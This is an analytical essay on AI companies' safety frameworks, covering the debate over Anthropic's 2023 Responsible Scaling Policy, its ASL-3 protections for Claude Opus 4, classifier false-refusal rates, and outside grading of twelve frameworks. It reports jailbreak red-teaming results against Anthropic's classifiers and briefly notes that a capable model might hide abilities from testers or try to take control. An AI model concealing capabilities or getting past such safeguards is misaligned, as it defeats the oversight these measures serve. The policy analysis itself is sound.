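Three of the policy's most prominent defenders had ties to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger worked there and had helped draft the policy. Paul Christiano, who had done much of the thinking behind METR's proposal, was one of the trust's first trustees. Holden Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, was married to its president. All three also wanted government regulation.

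Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) addressed people campaigning for a pause in AI development. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for an RSP to include that condition. He said even people who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that were practically impossible to meet. He thought companies and governments didn't know how to respond to a general call for a pause, but could act on a specific policy.

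He had political reasons too. Companies are more willing to give up possible future profits than current ones, so it is easier to get them to accept strict conditions on models that don't exist yet. Early successes also give campaigners more influence. And if 80% of an industry has accepted a safety standard while the rest carries on without it, the obvious solution is for governments to impose the standard on everyone. This last argument works only if the standard is worth imposing, or if governments are willing to improve it first.

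Hubinger's plan also depended on science that did not exist. He believed that careful testers could find out whether a model could do something dangerous, such as copy itself across the internet. But nobody could reliably test whether a model that could take control from people would try to. He therefore wanted companies to leave an "explicitly empty hole" in their policies for that test. Under his plan, governments would make the policies compulsory, researchers would learn to understand what happens inside a model, and companies that could not show that understanding would have to stop. He called this one story of how things could go well, and did not claim that it would happen by default.

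Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could reduce risk perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, giving developers time to manage the danger or pause. One reader called the estimate "wild", doubting that even a pause of several years would help so much if AI turned out to be very hard to control. Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI, and a much longer pause if the problem proved that hard. The reader then raised their own estimate, but only to a factor of about 1.25. If the initial risk were 10%, it would fall to 1% by Christiano's estimate and 8% by the reader's. Neither estimate is much evidence of what Anthropic's policy could achieve alone, since Christiano assumed that governments would act.

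He didn't think voluntary policies could replace that action. He thought a sufficiently competent government would already have regulated AI, and that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. But he expected RSPs to make regulation easier, because they would show lawmakers what companies already did and make it seem normal that safety might require serious precautions. He also said that in the discussions of voluntary RSPs he had seen, the likely alternative was less action.

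Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) went further toward the campaigners' position. If it were up to him, the world would pause immediately and enforce the pause through regulation. He put the risk of a world run by AI systems with the wrong goals at between 10% and 90% if companies developed advanced AI soon, on roughly their current course. But he was unsure about the partial pauses that campaigners were more likely to get. If a law temporarily banned large training runs but allowed companies to keep improving their chips and algorithms, progress after the ban could be much faster than before it.

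Karnofsky saw RSPs as a compromise with people who doubted the danger, and also with opponents of a pause who thought developers would solve the problems in time or who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. All of them could agree to stop if tests revealed a specific danger. He thought the most valuable step was getting wide agreement that a pause might be necessary, since people could revise the conditions later.

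### Risk thresholds, the name and weak laws

Siméon Campos, who had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, argued that RSPs lacked basic elements of risk management, including thresholds for risk itself. Anthropic had described abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but had not said what probability of catastrophe it would accept. It wrote, for example, that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. By contrast, US regulators require a nuclear reactor's design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

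Campos also objected that RSPs had no systematic procedure for finding dangers that nobody had thought of. This objection applies to the 2023 policy, which concentrated on misuse and on models acting autonomously, although Anthropic acknowledged that its tests were not comprehensive. It is harder to say how much numerical thresholds would have helped. A threshold makes a commitment easier to check only if someone can estimate the risk reasonably well, and Campos himself stressed how poorly people understood these models. He thought expert forecasts could provide the estimates, as they had in the early years of nuclear safety. When he informally asked some forecasters and researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, their answers were several times higher than 1%, up to 5%. He had not picked a representative sample of experts, and he proposed a proper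 risk assessment by forecasters and experts chosen by an independent body.

Campos called METR's escape clause the "white knight clause", because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is better than its rivals. He argued that every AI company could claim this, since none thinks of itself as the bad one. He was glad that Anthropic had included only a weakened version of the clause.

He objected that the name "responsible scaling" implies that scaling can be responsible and will continue. He thought "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate if nobody could rule out a 1% chance of extinction. He proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and wanted each one to open with a warning that it might not be sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as law, then point to another document describing measures that would be sufficient. The new name would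 not have made any model safer, but it would have reduced the danger of false assurance with almost no downside. Christiano accepted that the name might be wrong, because it was bad if "responsible" gave people a false sense of security.

Campos mainly feared that a weak version of the idea would become law. He expected companies to lobby for one, and thought policymakers would probably accept it because it differed from stronger versions only in technical details and nobody had quantified the risk. They might then have too little time to correct the mistake before AI became much more dangerous. Governments noticed the idea quickly. That autumn, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for policies of this kind in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to that government. This fits both Hubinger's hope and Campos's fear, since it shows only that the idea could spread.

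One supporter of RSPs found Campos's criticism frustrating because most of it showed that the policies were insufficient, which nobody disputed. The supporter cared about whether an insufficient policy makes better regulation easier or harder to pass, and expected many more opportunities to improve the law as AI became economically important. Campos had addressed this when he wrote about how little time there was. In terms of the earlier calculation, he expected a strong law to become much less likely and, if it passed, to come much later.

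The supporters responded to the worry about false assurance. On 26 October 2023, METR revised its post to say that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate global pause if one were achievable. Soon afterwards, Amodei told governments at the UK's AI summit that RSPs were a prototype for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called this a huge step in the right direction. He had worried that Anthropic would present its policy as the reasonable course and people who wanted a pause as extremists, which could make the policy harmful overall.

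Campos also objected to Karnofsky's idea of a compromise, saying that it was a compromise only with people who were less worried than Karnofsky and ignored those who were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that this was what he meant, and said that a deal with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. He had also written that it felt wrong to fight an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution. Another critic replied that a measure people mistook for a solution might not be an improvement.

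### How firm was the promise to pause?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had not specified any real conditions for stopping. He said the ASL-3 security measures were a list of things the company already planned to do and could complete whenever it liked, and he could not see how the policy would ever stop it from training when it wanted to continue. A defender replied that Anthropic would have to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready, but conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause.

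They were both right about the text. Anthropic had promised not to let its models' capabilities outpace a particular set of protections, which is different from promising to stop if the remaining danger was too great. The promise about deployment was stronger because, besides completing a list of measures, it required that experts try to get dangerous help from the model and fail. Mowshowitz also wrote in December 2023 that the policy had real force over deployment but much less over training.

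Mowshowitz also questioned the provision that let Anthropic declare a test too cautious and write a new one, since a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to use it. He acknowledged the opposite danger, that people will avoid setting off an alarm nobody can cancel. He called the undefined ASL-4 an "IOU". He said he was judging the policy as if he did not trust the company, because less trustworthy companies might copy it. He still praised Anthropic's security commitments and its promise to prepare financially for a pause.

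After the 2024 Seoul summit, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed the LessWrong post in which Hatfield-Dodds (2023) had announced the policy. Greenblatt wrote that the policy did not strictly require Anthropic to pause until its safeguards were sufficient, and that he didn't expect the company to do so. He wasn't demanding a pause, which he thought might be unwise given what other companies were doing, but he objected that Anthropic and its employees often used language that led people to expect one. He added that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were all clearly worse governed than Anthropic.

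Anthropic's own descriptions support much of this complaint. The company told the British government that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. A later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". But the 2023 policy did not specify what level of risk was acceptable.

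### Disagreements about the yardstick

Some of the dispute would have remained even if everyone had agreed about the facts, because Campos was comparing the policy with an acceptable level of risk, while Christiano was mostly comparing it with what would happen otherwise. Suppose an RSP reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. Christiano would have achieved his tenfold reduction, but Campos could still have called the result catastrophic. Christiano himself thought it reasonable to say that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible".

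Greenblatt instead compared the policy with how Anthropic presented it. His criticism could be correct even if the policy was the best in the industry and had greatly reduced risk.

Hubinger and the campaigners for a pause disagreed about what was feasible, which is partly a factual question. Hubinger thought a complete stop was not yet realistic. Several critics cited polls in which the American public favoured slowing AI down. A reader of Hubinger's post added that the more often Anthropic and METR called a moratorium unrealistic, the less realistic it would become. Polls alone cannot settle whether a pause is feasible, because people may support one without caring enough to vote for it, and a global pause would also need other countries to agree.

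### Predictions that events could test

Other disagreements were about what companies and governments would do. Some of the claims below were hopes or conditional forecasts, and people can disagree about what counts as "reasonably strong" or "ambitious".

| Source | What they expected or hoped for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | More than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months | Other developers publish nothing, or only vague policies |
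| METR | Outside criticism and practical experience would lead to better policies | Later versions are no stricter or more precise |
| Campos | Companies would not adopt ambitious policies without government intervention | Several companies do so voluntarily |
| Hubinger and Christiano | Voluntary policies would make binding regulation easier to pass | Legislators cite them as a reason not to act |
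| Karnofsky | If there was strong political support for strict rules, governments would treat company policies as a minimum | Despite such support, the law requires no more than companies already do |
| Campos | Companies would lobby for a weak version, and governments would probably accept it | The law requires clearly more than company policies |
| Anthropic | The ASL-3 requirements would be difficult to meet and would constrain the company, perhaps within a year or two | They make little difference to what the company does |
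| Habryka | The ASL-3 security requirements would never force Anthropic to pause | Anthropic stops training because its security is not ready |
| A reader of Hubinger's post | When it really mattered, companies might reinterpret their promises and press on, with governments' approval | A company stops at a point where a looser reading would have let it continue |

Even if Anthropic never paused, that alone would not show that Habryka was right about the promise. Anthropic would never have to pause if it always finished its safeguards before a model needed them, which is how the policy is meant to work. But it could also avoid pausing by weakening the requirements whenever they were about to take effect. Telling these cases apart requires comparing when Anthropic's models reached each threshold with when it completed the safeguards or changed the requirements.

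## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse

On 22 May 2025, twenty months after publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Until then, nobody could tell whether the policy would make the company do anything difficult.

Anthropic activated the protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. The capability threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, so it could no longer rule out that the model needed the protections. It acted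 early partly to practise running them before they were definitely needed, and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

### What Anthropic activated

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what a user asks and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of information about weapons. To build them, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists forbidden uses, plainly harmless uses, and uses that are close to forbidden ones but may be legitimate. A language model generates many examples of each, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) mentions that developers can easily adapt the classifiers to new threats by changing the list and generating new examples. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic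 was considering whether to add others.

Anthropic expected some users to get past the classifiers, so it also ran slower, more thorough checks on past conversations and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. It offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. Some customers do legitimate work that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic exempts them after vetting them by hand.

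Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. An employee who wants access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so stealing them would take a long time and the thief would be more likely to get caught. When Anthropic announced the protections, it called these limits preliminary and said it expected to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed was very difficult.

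### What the protections left out

Anthropic was open about many of the gaps. It believed that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to make such a weapon, and it designed the classifiers to prevent that much help. They were not meant to prevent other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, or to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker if a little advice would be enough, or if someone tried a route to a weapon that it had not focused on.

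The policy required Anthropic's safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm, not blocking every path or stopping every attempt. It admitted that people could read the standard more strictly. Anthropic's reading of this vague rule is sensible, but Anthropic also had to satisfy the rule it was interpreting. The 2023 policy had called for world-class experts to try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail. By May 2025, testers had extracted some dangerous information, usually of much lower quality than an unguarded model would give. Whether they failed depends on how much of this lower-quality information counts as success.

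The 2023 policy aimed to make stealing the model weights expensive even for states. The 2025 version did not aim to stop state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. According to Karnofsky, staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should prevent theft even by technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available, while others were aiming for less.

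### The missing definition of ASL-4

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest promises. In 2023, the company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of ASL-4 abilities. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reported that the policy in force at the launch contained no such tests.

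A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated", because an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define the next set in advance. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying that the board had to approve changes. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely accepted this, but replied that the original promise had been more specific. He also noted that Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up copy of the policy did.

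One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 reached ASL-3. That defence fits the wording of the promise better than its purpose, which was to have the next level ready in time. The immediate danger was probably small, because Anthropic could still compare Opus 4 with its general description of ASL-4 abilities, and it concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. The episode did more damage to the value of Anthropic's promises, because if a company can replace a commitment before it falls due, outsiders have to check every revision to know what it has promised.

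Commenters on Lovely's article thought another change was more serious. One wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements about a week before the launch. The version of the policy that excludes sophisticated insiders dates from 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic had its misuse safeguards running before it knew that it needed them, which is how an if-then commitment should work, but it revised the security standard just before it had to meet it. If Karnofsky is right that the stricter reading of that standard was unrealistic, the revision may have been sensible, but because of it nobody found out whether Anthropic would have delayed a model to meet that reading.

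### How well the classifiers work

Before the launch, Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of the classifiers by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The version that Anthropic prepared for launch blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that used known jailbreak techniques on biology questions. This second test provides little evidence about how well the classifiers would block new techniques.

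Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A novice who needs help for weeks would gain little from an occasional day of access. The same figure would be much more worrying if someone could get everything they needed in one sitting.

Even a successful jailbreak may not be very useful. Anthropic asked three groups of eight people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The group with an unguarded model did significantly better than the group with only the internet. The third group, which had a guarded model and a tool that applied a working jailbreak, did no better than the internet group. Anthropic warned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks, and eight people per group is a very small sample.

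Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In January 2026, it reported that its newest system added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers. The older system checked questions and answers separately, whereas the newer ones check each answer together with the question. This made the classifiers harder to fool but increased the compute they used by half, so Anthropic added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the latest system, the first check uses signals that Claude already produces while writing its answer, so it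 needs almost no extra compute, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second check.

The table below compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
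|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer checked together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Latest system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The gain in robustness is less certain than the fall in cost, which is large and easy to measure. Testers found only one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the latest system, compared with the three or four expected at the older system's failure rate. If each attempt were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even without any improvement.

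These testers found no way to get full answers to all eight questions from either the latest system or the one before it. Expert attackers outside the reward programme did find a way with the earlier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a known method for the latest system may therefore only reflect who has looked so far.

The average rate of false refusals also doesn't show which users are affected most. In an experiment that Anthropic described in 2025, retraining a classifier to block newly discovered attacks raised its false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The exemptions matter because biologists may notice the classifiers often, even though most users will rarely notice them.

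### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would resist jailbreaks less well without the policy, based on what he saw inside the company. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks. The departments that had to help disagreed about what was dangerous. But the policy had made resistance to jailbreaks a public goal, so the official in charge of the policy could take part in any decision that might weaken that resistance.

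Writing the safeguards report has also made it more awkward to weaken safeguards quietly, though it doesn't forbid doing so. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that when colleagues consider loosening a safeguard, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update.

The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster, which he thinks was good. But it also led the company to focus much of its effort on protecting the weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but suspects that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He also thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less demanding reading of ASL-3 security without the limits. He accepts some of the blame because he emphasised protecting the weights himself.

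He questions whether the classifiers were worth the effort, partly because he does not count novices with chemical or biological weapons among the very worst dangers from AI. He also asks whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many.

Karnofsky has a stake in how the protections are judged, since he worked on them and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy. His doubts are more believable than his praise for the classifiers, because they reflect badly on his own work, but they also support his case that the old policy needed changing. His account of how the company made decisions is still useful, since he was there for many of them, but it is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Commercial or public pressure might eventually have pushed Anthropic in the same direction. OpenAI also screens for biology with a first check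 that uses little compute and a second that uses more, as Cunningham and colleagues note, although its own safety framework could have led it to do so.

### Did the models really help novices?

Anthropic's safeguards are a waste of money if the danger they guard against does not exist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of that danger, a randomised trial. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, funded the trial. The researchers consulted both funders on the design but did not give them control over it.

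Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models included Claude Opus 4, and all of them ran without safety classifiers. The trial therefore comes close to testing what novices could have done with Opus 4 if Anthropic had released it unprotected. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

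The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users tended to get further through each task. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

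This is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that range means between 5% and 16% of novices would succeed with AI. The trial makes a huge effect unlikely, but it is compatible with AI having no effect or more than doubling a novice's chances.

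Anthropic's own smaller trial had found a clear benefit from a model without safeguards, but its participants only had to write a plan. Together, the two results suggest that good written advice does not easily turn into laboratory skill. Neither trial covered a whole attempt to make a weapon. For example, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so they did not test whether AI would help someone obtain them.

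The trial also tested mid-2025 models, which are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and Anthropic complained that more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

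Anthropic could not have waited for this evidence. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after the launch of Opus 4, and by then millions of people could have been using unprotected models. A precaution made sense if it was affordable, and Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard at "reasonable costs". The classifiers now add about 1% to computing costs and refuse one harmless request in 2,000, so they need to prevent very little expected harm to be worth running. The case for the original effort is less clear, because the early classifiers cost far more to run and nobody has published an estimate of what the staff could have achieved on other work.

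How much harm the classifiers prevent also depends on other companies' safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that widely known jailbreaks worked on most AI models without such classifiers, so an attacker could easily get lasting help from one of those. It has since reported that some other companies have added classifiers against biological weapons. If a novice can switch to the least protected capable model, improving that model's safeguards would do more good than strengthening Claude's further.

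## Twelve company safety frameworks graded against risk management in other industries

Protection against misuse therefore depends on every developer, not only Anthropic. Outsiders know the other developers' plans mostly from their safety frameworks, most of which appeared after companies made a promise to governments in Seoul in May 2024.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the main terms. Each company would publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them "intolerable". Companies would take advice on these thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their own governments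 where appropriate. A company that could not keep risks below its thresholds would, in the extreme, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

Some people who welcomed the commitments saw them as a step towards law. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the commitments would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

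Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and nine more companies later published one. Six others that had promised frameworks did not, according to SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) publish a full framework. The commitments probably helped spread the practice, but companies could ignore them without penalty. Laws in California and the EU have since given companies another reason to have a framework.

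### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve for SaferAI. They started from an earlier proposal that adapts the methods of industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Siméon Campos, who had criticized Anthropic's first policy for lacking basic elements of risk management, worked on both papers. From the proposal they derived 65 criteria in four groups, and gave each group equal weight:

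- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and whether it works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable signs would tell it to add safeguards or stop.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

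The researchers scored every framework on every criterion, giving 780 scores in total. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a reasonable treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups of criteria and another did it for governance, then two more checked all the scores. The researchers published their reasons and the passages they relied on, so companies can identify exactly where they disagree.

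Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. They graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite.)

A company that copied the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%.

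| Group | Median | Best company | Composite | Share of the median's shortfall that copying would close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 69% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 42% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 37% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 27% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% | 44% |

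Governance is the strongest area when judged by the best practices available, but the typical company does about as badly there as in other areas. Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area and point out that ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it, although the median score for risk identification is one percentage point lower than the median for risk analysis.

Some of the gaps are basic. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. None said what probability of severe harm it would accept, an omission Campos had complained about in 2023. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how likely such an outcome would have to be before it stopped. No company set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse,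 such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

### What companies could copy from one another

The composite shows how much of a framework's shortfall a company could make up by copying what other companies have already written. The median framework is 82 points short of a perfect score. Copying would gain 36 of those points, and the other 46 would require commitments that none of the twelve companies has made. Anthropic's framework is 66 points short, and copying would gain 20 of those.

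A company can fairly answer complaints about the 46 points by saying that nobody in its industry has done better. The 36 points are harder to excuse. The best practices include OpenAI's standing safety advisory group, G42's annual external audits and Anthropic's timetable for testing its models. A critic who asks for these is comparing the company with its competitors' published promises rather than with an ideal.

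Copying other industries would help AI companies most with governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve AI companies got 0% for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Copying would help least with risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have yet to adopt existing governance practices, but that some methods for risk analysis may still need to be invented.

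The 54% figure could overstate what is feasible. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers consider leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company whose models are further from the thresholds can promise an impressive response that it is unlikely to have to carry out. But the figure could also be too low, because it reflects the most that companies chose to promise, and they might have been able to promise more.

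The scores also don't measure safety, because the researchers graded whether a commitment was there, not whether it was any good. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. Tripling a score from 18% to 54% would not cut the risk to a third. The researchers graded only AI companies, so nobody knows how an airline or a nuclear operator would score on the same criteria.

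### Is the field too young for better scores?

Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a field this new, since the industries they used as models had decades to develop their methods. That is a good explanation for the lack of risk estimates. But they also found that commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it said. The field's newness is a poor excuse for this vagueness, because a company doesn't need new science to write "will" instead of "may", or to say who has the final decision.

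Two of the companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both frameworks became vaguer in places, which is further evidence that inexperience isn't the main cause. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version it replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and began to allow deployment decisions to take into account comparisons with competitors' risk.

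METR predicted in 2023 that criticism and experience would lead to better policies. The record so far is mixed. One improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and its internal use of models.

Companies have some reason to be vague. A company that commits too early to the wrong test may end up following a rule that no longer makes sense, and one that keeps to fixed thresholds may lose ground to competitors that don't. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they think it suits one meant for outside accountability much less well. They leave open which purpose frameworks should serve. In Seoul, however, the companies assured governments that they would provide accountable governance and public transparency, so they can't fairly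 ask outsiders to treat the frameworks as internal working papers.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more serious criticism than any low score. Writing for MIRI's website but in their own names, they reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in spring 2025, though all five companies have since revised them. They compare developing advanced AI to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones it can't detect yet. They found that most frameworks attempted the first, a few made some effort at the second, and hardly any dealt with the third.

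Collman and colleagues argue that this false confidence is built into the frameworks' wording. Google DeepMind, for instance, described what it would do with models "reaching" a threshold, where they would write "assessed as reaching". The difference matters because a test shows only the least a model can do. Testers may fail to bring out an ability, and a capable model might hide it.

Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic wrote that it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive AI but did not understand them well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that none of the dangers it had left untested posed a substantial risk. The researchers reply that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small.

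The paper argues that companies should estimate the total risk that remains after all safeguards, including risk from dangers nobody has identified, and stop if it is too high. Publishing the estimate would let people check and correct it, so the paper treats disputes over the numbers as a benefit. It says NASA publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

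The best reply is that a company can act on its uncertainty without putting a number on it. Anthropic did so when it activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. An estimate of unknown dangers would be largely guesswork by a company with a commercial interest in a low number. Publishing it could create the false assurance that the critics want to prevent.

This is a reasonable defence of companies that publish no total risk estimate, but acting early works only for dangers that a company is already testing for. The defence also doesn't explain why companies haven't said how much risk they would accept, which they could decide even if nobody could yet measure the risk accurately.

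One of the criticisms is now out of date, at least for the narrow range of topics that Anthropic's later classifiers cover. Collman and colleagues wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release, and saw no principled reason to expect improvement, but these classifiers have held up far better.

### Do the frameworks replace stricter standards?

The MIRI writers think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence now. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, instead regard such risks as speculative. They worry that companies use these risks to avoid the ordinary discipline of safety engineering, especially in military work.

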